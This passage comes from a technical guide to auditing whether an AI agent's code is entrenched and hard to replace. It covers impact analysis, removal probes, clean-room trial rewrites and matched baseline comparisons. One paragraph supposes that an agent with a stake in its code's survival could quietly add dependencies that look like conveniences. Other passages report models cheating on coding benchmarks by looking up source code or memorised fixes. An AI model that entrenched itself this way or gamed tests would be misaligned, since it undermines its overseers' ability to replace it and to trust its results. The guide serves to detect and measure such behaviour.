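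### Execution traces

Dynamic analysis requires a program that can run and tasks for it to perform. A tool inserts code at the start and end of every function to log each call and return, and the auditor runs the shop through a typical day. The impact set is every function that, according to the log, ran or resumed running after the first call to the changed function. *D2ABS* (2021) traces these methods back to the tool PathImpact. A later version, EAS, was faster, and Diver combined different kinds of program analysis for greater precision.

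Suppose the recorded day has one sale in dollars, an invoice and the owner's report. The impact set computed from the log contains `orders`, `web`, `invoices` and `reports`. It also contains `store` and `config`, which ran after the conversion but would work the same with any exchange rate. The set correctly leaves out `refunds`, but only by luck, because no customer wanted a refund that day.

*DISTEA* (2016), a dynamic impact-analysis tool for programs that run as several processes, averaged 56.9% precision and 100% recall on five randomly selected queries. High recall is unsurprising because the tool's rule for what counts as affected is generous, and the figure can cover only code that ran while the tool was recording. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Dynamic Metrics and Software Quality* (2021) counts this narrow focus as an advantage because it gives detailed results about one scenario.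 The same focus is the main weakness for someone replacing a module, because the recording can miss code that runs rarely, such as year-end accounts.

Traces can still reveal dependencies that the source code doesn't show. A log of function calls inside the shop would miss the export script, which is a separate program, but an operating system can log which program opens which file. If that log runs overnight, it will show `rates` writing the cache file and the script reading it.

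An auditor who hands the log to a language model should summarise it first. *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) tested an agent on fixing reported problems, a different task that also depends on understanding what a program does. The agent solved 74.2% of its tasks with structured summaries of traces, 68.2% without the tracing tool, and only 65.8% with raw traces.

### Files that change together

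Files that keep changing together probably depend on each other in some way. Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*, built a tool called ROSE around this idea and published their evaluation in 2005. ROSE looks for rules of the form "when A changes, B changes too" and gives each one two numbers:

support = the number of commits that changed both A and B

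confidence = support / the number of commits that changed A

In the programming environment Eclipse, for example, programmers had changed a certain list of settings in 11 commits. Ten of those commits also changed the function that fills in the default values and a separate text file, so the rule had a support of 10 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. Confidence depends on the rule's direction. The file that contains the list had changed 40 times and the text file 69 times, including 20 times together, so the confidence was 20/40, or 0.50, from the first file to the second and 20/69, or 0.29, from the second to the first.

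In tests on eight open-source projects, ROSE received one changed item from each commit in the test period and could suggest up to ten others, using only earlier history. It made suggestions for 66% of these queries. When it did, precision averaged 29% and recall 33%, and at least one of its top three suggestions was right 70% of the time. Recall was higher, at 44%, for commits that only edited existing code.

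A second test removed one item from each commit and checked whether ROSE warned about the gap. This time, ROSE used only rules with a support of at least 3 and a confidence of at least 0.9. About two thirds of its suggestions were right, and it raised a false alarm on only 2% of complete commits, but it issued a warning for only about 3% of the missing items. An auditor who used such strict settings would get very few warnings and could mistake that for a clean result.

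Co-change mining finds links that code analysis has trouble finding. In the Python project, a C function and a Python function changed together in 10 of 11 commits. In the shop, the method would find the export script if it were in the same repository and people had edited it whenever the cache file's format changed, but would miss it if it were on the accountant's own computer.

The typical false alarm is a pair of files that changed together only because someone tidied them up at the same time. The scoring is also flawed because it counts a suggestion as correct if a programmer changed the item, whether or not the change was necessary. A tool is therefore penalized for suggesting a necessary edit that the programmer forgot.

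A new module may build up a usable history quickly. Zimmermann and colleagues found that in Eclipse, a busy project, precision and recall came close to their best values in under a month. However, *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) notes that early commits may turn into noise as dependencies change, and varies the share of history it uses from a quarter to all of it. Commit size also matters. ROSE ignored any change that affected more than 30 items, because those were often merges of whole branches. An agent that rewrites a module and everything around it in one commit would leave no usable record for such a tool.

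### Language models as impact analysts

A language model can read code, comments and a bug report together, so it might be able to tell which of the graph's candidates need an edit. Stengg and colleagues tried this on their 263 commits. Each model received the seeds, the bug report and the list from the static tool, and could add or remove items. In the three-agent version, one agent collected evidence on each candidate, one revised the list and one put it into the required format.

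| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tool alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, one prompt | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus, one prompt | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three agents | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

(Each figure is an average over commits, which is why the F1 scores are lower than the formula would give for the two columns beside them.)

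Two of the three models doubled precision with a single prompt, mostly by filtering out candidates that were structurally linked but didn't need to change. The three-agent version also raised recall. It took a median of 11 seconds and about 0.6 US cents per commit, so neither speed nor cost is an obstacle. The best method still missed about two thirds of the impacted code, and about two thirds of what it listed was wrong.

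The models also differed in consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash with one prompt gave the same list in all three runs for 262 of the 263 commits, compared with 110 for Qwen3 Coder Plus and 57 for GPT-5.4 Mini. An auditor would struggle to defend a finding that changes from one run to the next.

An earlier test had even worse results. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, gave GPT-5 the names of the seeds in 40 commits and a link to the project's code before the change. Its median precision and recall were both zero, so for at least half the commits it correctly named no impacted items. GPT-5 reached an F1 of at least 0.22 on a quarter of the commits, or at least 0.40 when it also saw the changed lines.

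These are cheap or old models, and those in the 2026 test had no access to the rest of the code. The strongest models of late 2026 can search a repository and run its tests, so they would probably do better, but neither test measured that. Good scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known bug-fixing benchmark, don't establish this either, because a model can earn them without often having to work out what else a change affects. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) calculates that only 14.2% of the benchmark's tasks change more than one file, compared with 85.6% in the newer SWE-bench Pro.

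Models have done much better on impact analysis for written requirements. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o found 85.7% of the requirements that a change affected, and people had to inspect only 3.0% of all the requirements. This isn't a reason to expect better results on code, because requirements are sentences and a set of them can fit into one prompt.

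*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes an impact-analysis agent that would show reviewers which modules a change affects and how central the changed code is. The paper does not test the agent, so it provides no evidence on accuracy.

### Removal probes

All of these methods predict what would break. An auditor with a test copy of the system can also run a removal probe, which involves disabling the module or replacing it with a stub (a stand-in that accepts the same calls but does no real work) and recording what fails.

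To test `rates`, the auditor would copy the shop, restore the copy to a known state, and run all the tests and scheduled jobs to confirm that they pass. The auditor would then replace `rates` with a stub that returns an error for every call, run everything again, and note each failure and where it started. The auditor would restore the copy before the next probe.

The auditor has to delete everything that `rates` left behind, because if the old cache file is still on disk, the export script will carry on with yesterday's rates and seem unaffected. Failures also cascade, so `web` will fail because `orders` did, although nobody needs to edit `web`. A caller that catches the error and carries on may hide a real dependency. Some tests fail at random on unchanged code, so Kamalı and colleagues warn against relying on a single run. Running the untouched copy several times shows which failures to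 ignore.

The closest published work is Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*. They restored a system, applied one change to a component rather than removing it, ran the tests of the components that depend on it, and recorded what broke. Every change first had to pass the component's own tests, so the person making the change would not have seen these failures.

The graph did poorly against these records. On artificial systems, where the researchers controlled the dependencies, reachability had an F1 of 0.431, compared with 0.571 for a small language model trained on earlier results. Reachability was still better at finding breaks along dependencies in the graph, but the model did better where the graph had gaps. On real open-source libraries, 137 of 984 recorded changes broke something that the graph had missed.

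In the same study, 337 random changes to real libraries passed the library's own tests, but about 16% of them broke a dependent package in a way the graph had not predicted. The rate rose to 24% when the researchers targeted components where earlier results had already contradicted the graph, so an auditor who finds one hidden dependency has reason to look for more in the same place.

Running the tests can also work better than predicting their outcome. Su and colleagues scored plans for protecting other services from a change, on 40 tasks in the artificial systems. Each plan started at 1 and lost 0.25 for every service left broken, 0.05 for every service fixed in advance, 0.05 for shipping the change, and a set amount for each check. Plans based on reachability averaged 0.685, and those based on the trained model averaged 0.757. Checking every dependent service scored 0.826 when the deduction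 per check was 0.01, and 0.780 when it was 0.02. The researchers chose those deductions, and slow tests could reverse the order. But for a shop with eight modules, running all the tests is clearly practical.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Replacing `rates` with a stub that only returns errors identifies its callers but not the behaviour they rely on, which can go well beyond what is documented. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, points out that users can force a project's maintainers to stay compatible with behaviour they never wanted to keep.

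In the shop, `invoices` converts each total again and does not print a bill if the result differs from the recorded sale. This has always worked because the agent's `rates` reuses the rate from an earlier sale that day, though no interface specifies this behavior. A replacement that read the rate file every time would match the documentation, but if the bank corrected the file at noon, the shop could no longer print invoices for the morning's sales.

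Callers can also come to rely on smaller things. `orders` may look for a particular error when a customer picks an unknown currency. If the new module returns an empty value instead, `orders` may record a sale at zero. Stengg and colleagues describe a function that returns a sorted list. If someone changes the sorting, callers that relied on the old order need edits, although every call still looks valid. Kamalı and colleagues mention that a one-line change to a default timeout or data format can affect many modules.

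The auditor can find such dependence by leaving the real `rates` in place and wrapping it in a stub that passes every call through but changes one behaviour its interface doesn't guarantee. In one run the stub lists the currencies in reverse order, in another it raises a different type of error, and in a third it doesn't reuse earlier rates. If the invoice tests fail only in the third run, the auditor knows that `invoices` relies on that reuse and which lines to look at. Removing `rates` altogether would have broken every caller at once, making this dependence impossible to isolate.

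Code can become entrenched in this way without the agent doing anything more. People and agents add dependencies whenever they write code that calls the module, and these build up for as long as the module is in use. A baseline that has never been in service will therefore look easier to replace than it would after similar use. An agent with a stake in its code's survival could speed this up by writing more cache files or returning more data than anyone asked for, and each addition would look like a convenience.

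A probe that finds no failures is weak evidence unless the tests are good. For example, if no test prints a morning invoice after a correction at noon, skipping the reuse of rates will cause no visible failure. In their simulated systems, Su and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that a broken service's own tests detect the problem 12% of the time. At that rate, with three broken callers and independent tests, the chance that all the tests miss the problem is 0.88³, or 68%. If each caller's tests caught 90% of breaks, the chance would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. An auditor can roughly estimate the detection rate by deliberately breaking a few callers and counting how many of the breaks the tests catch.

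### Many small edits or one hard one

The size of an impact set is a poor guide to the work involved. If a replacement renames a function, 200 callers may need an edit, but a tool can update them all in a minute. The export script is only one entry in the set, but fixing it means finding out who wrote it, what the accountant's software requires and whether anyone has a test for it. That could easily take longer than fixing `orders` and `invoices` together. The 30-hour estimate for replacing the agent's `rates` did not include the script, so both *R* and *E* are too low.

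Precision, recall and F1 don't capture this difference, since they count every miss and every false alarm equally. Su and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared their trained model's predictions with a copy of the true answers, to which they had added random errors until both had the same F1. The model's predictions led to better plans for fixing services in advance but worse choices between alternative changes, because the two sets contained different errors.

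Finding the affected code often takes more effort than making the intended change, according to a survey of the field cited by Stengg and colleagues. An auditor should therefore record, for each entry in the impact set, what edit it needs and how long that took to discover. Even if `refunds` needs no edit, somebody still has to spend an hour checking.

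## Trial rewrites by independent agents

A trial rewrite is the most direct way to find out how hard `rates` is to replace. An agent that had no part in the original writes a new version from a description of what the module does, and the auditor puts it into a test copy of the shop. A removal probe shows what breaks when the module is gone. A trial rewrite also shows whether another implementation can take over and how much work that takes.

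### The protocol

The experiments described below rebuilt whole libraries, whole programs or single functions, so an auditor has to adapt their methods to one module inside a running system. The steps would be:

1. Choose the boundary, meaning the exact code that the new version will replace.
2. Freeze the interface, so that nobody changes the calls and data formats during the trial.
3. Write a specification of the module's behaviour.
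4. Split the tests into visible ones, which the rewriter can run, and held-out ones.
5. Give the specification and the visible tests to a fresh agent that has no access to the original source.
6. Put its version into the test copy and run the held-out tests, first with every caller unchanged and then with whatever edits to callers the new version needs.
7. Record the tests passed, the callers edited, the time, the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and every occasion on which a person helped.

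The result depends on how much code the auditor chooses to replace. With the agent's `rates`, the auditor could replace the module alone or include the code in `orders` that supports its lookup. Including that code would make the new version responsible for part of the sales records, which have nothing to do with converting currencies. It's simpler to replace the module alone and count edits outside it separately, since those edits are part of what the auditor wants to measure.

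Freezing the interface can hide the problem the auditor is looking for. If the list of things to preserve includes the cache file, the rewriter will reproduce it, the nightly export script will keep working, and the trial will show no edits to callers. But the new version will have the same unwanted dependency as the old one. The frozen interface should therefore contain only what the module's job requires, so that the export script fails during the trial and the results include the work of repairing it.

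*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) proposes a specification template with five parts: requirements, contracts (conditions that must always hold), interfaces, tests, and operating targets such as speed. A specification for `rates` would have to state which day's rate applies, how to round half a cent, and what happens when a customer picks an unknown currency. Usually someone has to read the old code to find this out, and that person can't also do the rewrite. Engineers call this separation clean-room engineering. One team studies the old system and writes the specification, and a second team builds from it without ever seeing the source. The first team's hours count towards *R* as time spent recovering undocumented behaviour.

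*ProgramBench* lets models run the original program while they rebuild it, but keeps them from seeing its source code. It sets the file's permissions so that models can't read or decompile it, removes leftovers from the build, and cuts off the internet. In an experiment that restored internet access but told the models that cheating was not allowed, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of the flagged runs, the model had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so blocking access is much more dependable than detecting cheating afterwards.

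Human help during a trial rewrite is easy to overlook and can completely change the result. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) limited their operator to pasting fixed prompts and sending the word "Continue", so anyone can count the interventions.

### What a result means

If the new version passes every held-out test and no caller needs an edit, that is good evidence against entrenchment. It means that, within what the tests cover, the interface and the specification contained everything the rest of the shop relies on.

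A failure has at least four possible causes, and each needs its own control. Suppose the auditor has 40 held-out tests and the rewritten `rates` fails nine of them. (These results are invented.)

| Failed tests | Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on rounding half a cent | weak rewriter | a second agent passes both with the same specification |
| 1 on an unknown currency | incomplete specification | the rewriter passes after the auditor adds a line about the error |
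| 2 on converting through a third currency | hard function | several strong agents fail both, and fail them again when they rewrite the baseline |
| 4 on printing invoices after a rate correction at noon | entrenchment | the same agents have no such failures when they rewrite the baseline |

An auditor who reported only the pass rate, 31 out of 40, would be blaming the module for five failures that have other causes.

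An incomplete specification can be hard to tell from entrenchment. The invoices would also print if the auditor added the line "reuse the rate from an earlier sale that day". But the rewriter would then have to look up earlier sales, and might well rebuild the loop with `orders`. So the auditor should record how long each missing line took to discover, and check the new version's dependencies before counting a test as passed. If the shop really needs one rate per day, the line belongs in the specification from the start.

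An auditor can also find gaps in a specification by letting the rewriter run the old module without reading its code, as *ProgramBench* does. The auditor can run the trial twice, first without a running copy of the module and then with one. Failures that disappear in the second trial probably come from behaviour that nobody wrote down. This only works if the rewriter tries the right input, and few would think to record a sale, change the rate file and convert again.

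The result of a first attempt is weak evidence of whether code resists replacement. Moumoula and colleagues had five agents each rewrite one program under three different prompts, and 14 of the 15 rewrites initially failed the tests. All 15 passed after the agents had time to repair them. Those agents could consult the original code, which a rewriter in an audit can't, but the auditor should still allow time for repairs before counting a rewrite as a failure.

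The trial is also harder than a real replacement, because the shop's owner can read the old `rates` at any time. A failed trial shows that some necessary knowledge exists only in the code, but the owner might still be able to recover it from there. *R* should include the effort that recovery would take.

### Rebuilding 29 libraries

The published experiment closest to this protocol is in *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether an agent could rebuild a software library from design documents that a language model had recovered from the library's code.

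The experiment covered 29 Python libraries, most of them with no more than about 8,000 lines of code. For each library, two language models separately wrote a statement of what its users want (the "intent"), a list of requirements and a description of the architecture. They worked from the dependency graph and supporting files such as the readme, but not the full source. One model wrote about twice as much as the other. A coding agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then rebuilt each library from scratch, using either the intent alone or all three documents. Either way, it also received 30% of the tests and a contract naming the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. The result was evaluated on the other 70% of the tests. Each combination of library, model and document set had three runs, which gave 340 valid runs in total.

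| | Intent only | All three documents |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Visible tests passed | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| Module F1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Runs that used all 1,000 steps allowed | 68% | 70% |
| Length of the task description, in tokens | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The difference in held-out tests could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.8, and results for individual libraries ranged from 21.9 points worse with the extra documents to 24.3 points better.

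Module F1 measures how closely the agent's division of the library into modules matched the original's, excluding modules the contract had already named. The rise from 0.54 to 0.63 is statistically significant and comes mostly from higher recall, meaning the agent recreated more of the original's modules.

The 33.7% figure is not good evidence that these libraries are hard to replace. The agent could run the visible tests as often as it liked and still failed half of them, and hidden knowledge in the old code does little to explain those failures. Across both conditions, 69% of runs used up their 1,000 steps, and Sas and colleagues suggest that this limit may have lowered the pass rate. A stronger agent or a larger budget might have produced a very different figure for the same libraries.

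The documents had weaknesses too. A dependency graph reveals little about how code behaves, and on a larger sample of 1,000 projects, another language model rated the correctness of the two models' documents at 3.0 and 2.4 out of 5. The low pass rate therefore reflects a limited rewriter, a tight budget and incomplete specifications. The experiment compared two conditions that shared all three problems, so their effects didn't need to be separated. Auditors do need to separate them, and an easy first step is to compare results on visible and held-out tests. If a rewriter can't pass the tests it can see, its failures on held-out tests are very weak evidence about the module.

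The module F1 result gives an auditor a reason to withhold architecture documents, which made the new code more like the old code without clearly making it work better. If the rewriter of `rates` received a diagram with an arrow from `rates` to `orders`, it would be more likely to build that dependency again, and the trial would miss what it was meant to find. The experiment added the requirements and architecture documents together, so requirements may carry some of the same risk, and the auditor should check them for design decisions.

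Sas and colleagues rebuilt complete libraries and judged them by the libraries' own tests. They did not put the new versions into programs that depended on the old ones, so they did not measure how many callers would need editing.

### Small functions and larger programs

Di Santi's experiment had the opposite outcome. He froze two specifications, one for calculating the price of an order and one for deciding whether a user has permission to do something. GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote ten implementations of each in a low-level language that compilers use, with no implementation serving as input for another. All ten pricing programs passed all 1,013 of their test cases, and all ten permission programs passed all 1,020 of theirs.

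The pricing specification shows how much detail this took. It gave the discount for each order size and the tax rate for each jurisdiction, required whole-number arithmetic for money, and fixed the rounding rule at every step. It required an error for an unknown jurisdiction so that no order would silently go untaxed. A module like the baseline `rates` is about this size, and a good agent should be able to replace it when given a specification of this quality.

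Several things limit the comparison. Ten passes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. All the programs came from one model. Neither task involved stored data or other modules, and Di Santi warns that a regenerated program can lose structural decisions that existing data depend on, a problem he calls "regeneration amnesia". An auditor of `store` would face this problem. Most importantly, the tests came from the same specification as the programs, so they could not check behaviour that nobody had written down, which is where the trouble with the agent's `rates` lies.

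The 200 programs in *ProgramBench* are at the difficult end of the range. They run from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code and 770 hidden tests. At the benchmark's launch in May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. According to Snorkel AI, which interviewed one of the benchmark's developers, GPT-5.5 later became the first model to solve a task completely. The program was cmatrix, which shows characters falling down the screen.

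Those launch models are now old. When independent testers tried the newer Claude Fable 5, its safeguards made it refuse some prompts or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the rate of such fallbacks on *ProgramBench* at 100%. An auditor could therefore test the wrong model without noticing, so the record should include which model answered.

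*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to current ability. It replaced the runnable original with a detailed written specification for 165 of the *ProgramBench* programs. GPT-6 Astra's implementations passed 92.7% of the reference tests and Claude Opus 5's passed 91.8%, compared with 66.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 65.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Every model received the same specifications, so the choice of rewriter alone changed the pass rate by up to 27 points. Yet Luna scored 20 out of 20 for Di Santi, which shows how much the size of the job matters.

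The specifications in *TestSuiteBench* were unusually complete. An agent derived them from the reference tests. Egashira and colleagues then repeatedly generated programs and tests from each specification, separated failures caused by the specification from those caused by the model, and corrected the specification. They stopped when the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures in generated tests. An auditor can use the same procedure, but each correction moves information from the held-out tests into the specification, so a separate group of tests has to stay untouched until the end.

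A failed rewrite of a small module is therefore more informative than the results for the 29 libraries suggest, if the model is strong and the specification is thorough. But difficulty still depends on what the module does. In *ProgramBench*, different models did well and badly on broadly the same programs, so when several good agents fail to rewrite a module, its task may just be hard.

### What makes a rewriter independent

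An independent rewriter has had no access to the original source, has no stake in the original's survival, and doesn't share the original author's blind spots. Denying access to the source is the easiest condition to enforce. The requirement of having no stake rules out the agent that wrote the module, because models in the self-preservation study judged switching costs differently depending on which system they were playing. Nobody can fully guarantee that the rewriter doesn't share the author's blind spots.

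Low similarity between old and new code doesn't show that whoever wrote the new code was kept from seeing the old. In March 2026 the Python library chardet, which detects how a text file encodes its characters, released a version that its maintainer described as a ground-up rewrite by a coding agent. The library's original author objected that people who had seen the old code were still bound by its licence. The maintainer responded with results from JPlag, a tool that looks for copied code even when names in it have been changed. The highest similarity it found between the old and new versions was 1.29%.

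Moumoula and colleagues tested how informative such a score is by having three agents rewrite six open-source Python projects from scratch, three times each, with the original code in the workspace. Of these 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag and six below 5%. Rewrites of different projects scored as high as 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals. Scores also varied widely between identical runs, so anyone who wanted a low score could keep rerunning the agent.

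The researchers then looked for subtler traces, such as distinctive constants and outside libraries. One researcher wrote an independent version of each project. On average, the independent versions shared 50% of the original's distinctive details and the agents' rewrites shared 44%. Both overlapped with the original because anyone who writes a face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same tools. Neither kind of trace could distinguish the rewrites from the independent versions, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only six independent versions.

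The session record, including the prompts, the logs and the contents of the workspace, did reveal access to the old code, so an auditor should keep all of it. For `rates`, a rewriter that had read the old code could copy its reuse of earlier rates without mentioning it. The morning invoices would then print, and the specification would look complete when it wasn't.

Workspace rules can't remove what a model learned in training. Endor Labs, a software security company, confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by using a published fix it had memorized. Sas and colleagues accepted that their agent might have memorized the libraries it was rebuilding, but this would have helped both of their conditions equally. Memorization therefore wouldn't bias the comparison between conditions, but it could have inflated the absolute pass rates.

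*ProgramBench* tried to discourage recall by making models write in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, perhaps because the rule pushed them towards languages they handle better. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of recall. The shop's `rates` is private, so a model is unlikely to have seen it, but a rewriter from the same model family might still arrive at the same lookup, because the habit behind the original came from the same training.

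The classic evidence on shared blind spots is an experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program so that their mistakes won't coincide. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), had students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than if their faults had been independent. Programmers who had never seen each other's work tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

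Models from competing companies also tend to miss the same faults. Egashira and colleagues measured how many planted faults each model's tests caught. Claude Opus 5 missed 46% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each missed about 62%. If the misses had been independent, about 18% of the faults (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62) would have been missed by all three models. The actual share was 41%.

An auditor therefore shouldn't treat repeated failures as independent evidence. If three agents each had a 20% chance of failing the noon-correction test, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8%, and the auditor might conclude that something must be wrong with `rates`. If the agents shared blind spots, the chance could be close to 20%. Ten runs of one model, like Di Santi's, are even less independent. Using models from several developers and perhaps one human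 programmer helps, but agreement among them still isn't proof.

### The tests as judge

A trial can only be as good as its held-out tests. Few modules have enough of them, so the auditor will probably ask an agent to write more, but current agents are much better at building software than at testing it.

*TestSuiteBench* measured how many planted faults an agent's tests catch. Its 165 programs have an average of 74 mutants each, which are copies of the program with one planted fault that breaks a single requirement. An agent reads the specification and writes a full set of tests without seeing any version of the program. The tests from Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of the mutants, those from GPT-6 Astra 50.1%, and those from each of the other four models less than 40%. Most of the tests were correct. Of those from Opus 5, 96% passed on the original program, so an auditor who checked only that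 would not notice how many faults the set misses.

The tests were weak mostly because they left cases out. One specification required a search command to accept several files, but Sol's tests only gave it one, so they missed a mutant that ignored every file after the first. The auditor of `rates` should expect similar gaps. An agent will test a conversion and, separately, a corrected rate file, but may never test a conversion made before the correction followed by an invoice made after it.

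Letting Sol also run the original program barely raised its score, from 37.7% to 38.1%. But on 30 programs with extensive official documentation, the share of mutants it caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documents instead of the researchers' specifications. An auditor who has only ordinary documentation should therefore expect weak tests.

The auditor could instead write tests that record what the module does now. Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, did this for the user interface of a commercial web application with about 19,000 lines of code and almost no tests. The models wrote 382 tests and kept only those that passed on the existing code. A developer reviewed each batch, and the team planted faults to find tests that caught nothing. Without supervision, close to 40% of the models'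 unit tests had been ineffective, raising the coverage figures by running the code but not detecting when it broke. The team then used the finished tests to check for breakage during a large reorganisation of the same code.

Tests written from the module's current behaviour would capture the reuse of earlier rates, which tests written from the documentation would miss, but they would also capture every bug and accident. If the old `rates` happens to list currencies in alphabetical order, a rewrite that lists them differently will fail, even if nobody cares about the order. Tests from the documentation therefore tend to understate how hard a module is to replace, and tests from current behaviour tend to overstate it. The auditor can use both and label each test by whether anyone promised the behaviour it checks. When a rewrite fails a test of unpromised behaviour, the auditor can use the wrapping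 stub from the removal probes to check whether any caller relies on that behaviour.

Tests from existing code may also be unable to judge a new implementation. Smolić and colleagues protected code that kept much of its old content while moving between files, and they allowed small changes to the tests when names changed. A rewrite made without seeing the source will have different internal functions, and any test that calls the old ones will fail before it checks anything. Chad Fowler, a software engineer, says in The Phoenix Architecture's *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase* (2025) that tests are at the wrong boundary if rewriting the service in another language would invalidate them. He recommends testing inputs and outputs, the data that passes between components, and rules that hold for any implementation, such as "balances never go negative".

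For `rates`, the auditor could also run the old and new versions on a month of recorded requests and investigate every difference in their outputs. Moumoula and colleagues also judged their rewrites by comparing outputs on the same inputs, but their five or six test cases per project ran only 20% to 58% of the original's lines, so a rewrite could pass with errors in code the tests never reached. A month of the shop's real requests would cover more, but would not reveal the invoice problem unless the bank corrected a rate that month.

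### Whether failure is a diagnosis

Fowler's essay makes a broader argument that bears on how to interpret a failed trial. He thinks of code as a cache, a temporary copy of what a team understands about its system. Because models have made code easy to produce, he argues, the lasting asset is the set of checks that defines what the system has to do. If a team deletes its code and can't confidently regenerate it, he calls that "a diagnosis", because it shows that everything important existed only in the code.

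Oren Eini, a software developer who reviews changes to a project with over a million lines, argues in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that a rewrite loses more than it gains, even when it's quick. Old code has been through review, correction and real use, and has "survived the production environment and production loads", while its replacement has been through none of this. He describes spending a week with an agent to get some behaviour exactly right, then returning six months later and letting a model rewrite it all. The code is easy to produce again, but the decisions from that week are lost. He also cites Hyrum's law and thinks it takes surprisingly few users before somebody depends on accidental behaviour.

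Eini's objection is strongest against teams that routinely regenerate working code. It is weaker against a trial in a test copy, because the old `rates` stays in service whatever the result and the auditor can throw the new version away. The objection still affects the estimate of *R*, because if the shop ever switches to the new module, somebody will have to review it and watch it in use, and that work belongs under testing. Replacing the baseline would require much of the same work, so it raises *R* more than *E*.

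Fowler is right that a failed regeneration is informative, but he infers the cause too quickly. The agent in the experiment with 29 libraries failed half the tests it could see, and better checks would not have fixed that. Even when his diagnosis is correct, it does not show whether the shop needs the undocumented behaviour or the agent added it for no good reason.

Fowler admits that lasting checks are also harder to write than the code they describe, because most systems follow rules that nobody has put into words. The results from *TestSuiteBench* suggest that agents can't yet take over that work, even with much better specifications than most teams have. Until they can, a team that accepts regenerated code whenever its tests pass will sometimes lose the behaviour that Eini worries about, and won't know until a customer notices the loss.

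## Comparing agent-written code with baseline implementations

A trial rewrite might confirm that replacing the agent's `rates` takes 30 hours, but currency conversion in a working shop might take that long to replace whoever wrote it. The figure looks high only when compared with the 16 hours it takes to replace the baseline. A count of callers or a list of failed tests is just as hard to interpret alone, so an auditor needs a baseline version and has to treat both versions the same way.

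Researchers comparing agents' code with people's have mostly measured how well the code supports later work or how long it lasts. They have not measured how much effort it takes to replace.

### What to hold fixed

The agent's code and the baseline must do the same job. If an accountant wants one exchange rate per day, for example, the baseline must provide that too. Both must also offer the calls and data formats the job requires, but the comparison still includes extras, such as a cache file the agent added.

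The surrounding system is harder to hold fixed, because a module already in use has gained users that a new baseline lacks. The auditor can install each version in its own copy of the same snapshot of the shop. One agent can then carry out the same later tasks, such as adding gift vouchers, in both copies before anyone tries to replace `rates`, so that the comparison captures the dependence that builds up with use.

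The replacements for the agent-written code and the baseline have to be evaluated with the same tests and made by the same rewriter on the same budget. A person who has replaced one version already knows the problem when starting on the other, so the order should be random. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Neither a human nor an agent rewriter should know which version is suspected of resisting replacement.

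With *n* matched modules, write *A*ᵢ for the agent's version of module *i* and *B*ᵢ for its baseline. The estimate of the average excess replacement cost is

mean *E* = [*R*(*A*₁) + … + *R*(*A*ₙ)] / *n* − [*R*(*B*₁) + … + *R*(*B*ₙ)] / *n*

If several rewriters try the same module, each *R* is the average of their costs. The hours below are invented.

| Module | Agent's version | Baseline | Difference |
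|---|---|---|---|
| rates | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| invoices | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| reports | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| store | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| Mean | 36.5 | 32.5 | 4 |

Each of the agent's modules should be compared with a baseline that does the same job, because modules differ so much in size. If the four baselines did different jobs from the agent's four modules, the spread from 9 to 85 hours would hide a difference of 4 hours. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, would be about 24 hours. Matching by job cancels most of that spread and reduces the standard error to 3.4 hours, which is still too large to rule out an average difference of zero with only four modules.

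The auditor should also report the individual differences, because the average doesn't show where the excess is. `rates` accounts for 14 of the 16 excess hours in the table, and an agent that entrenched one module in 50 would hardly change the mean.

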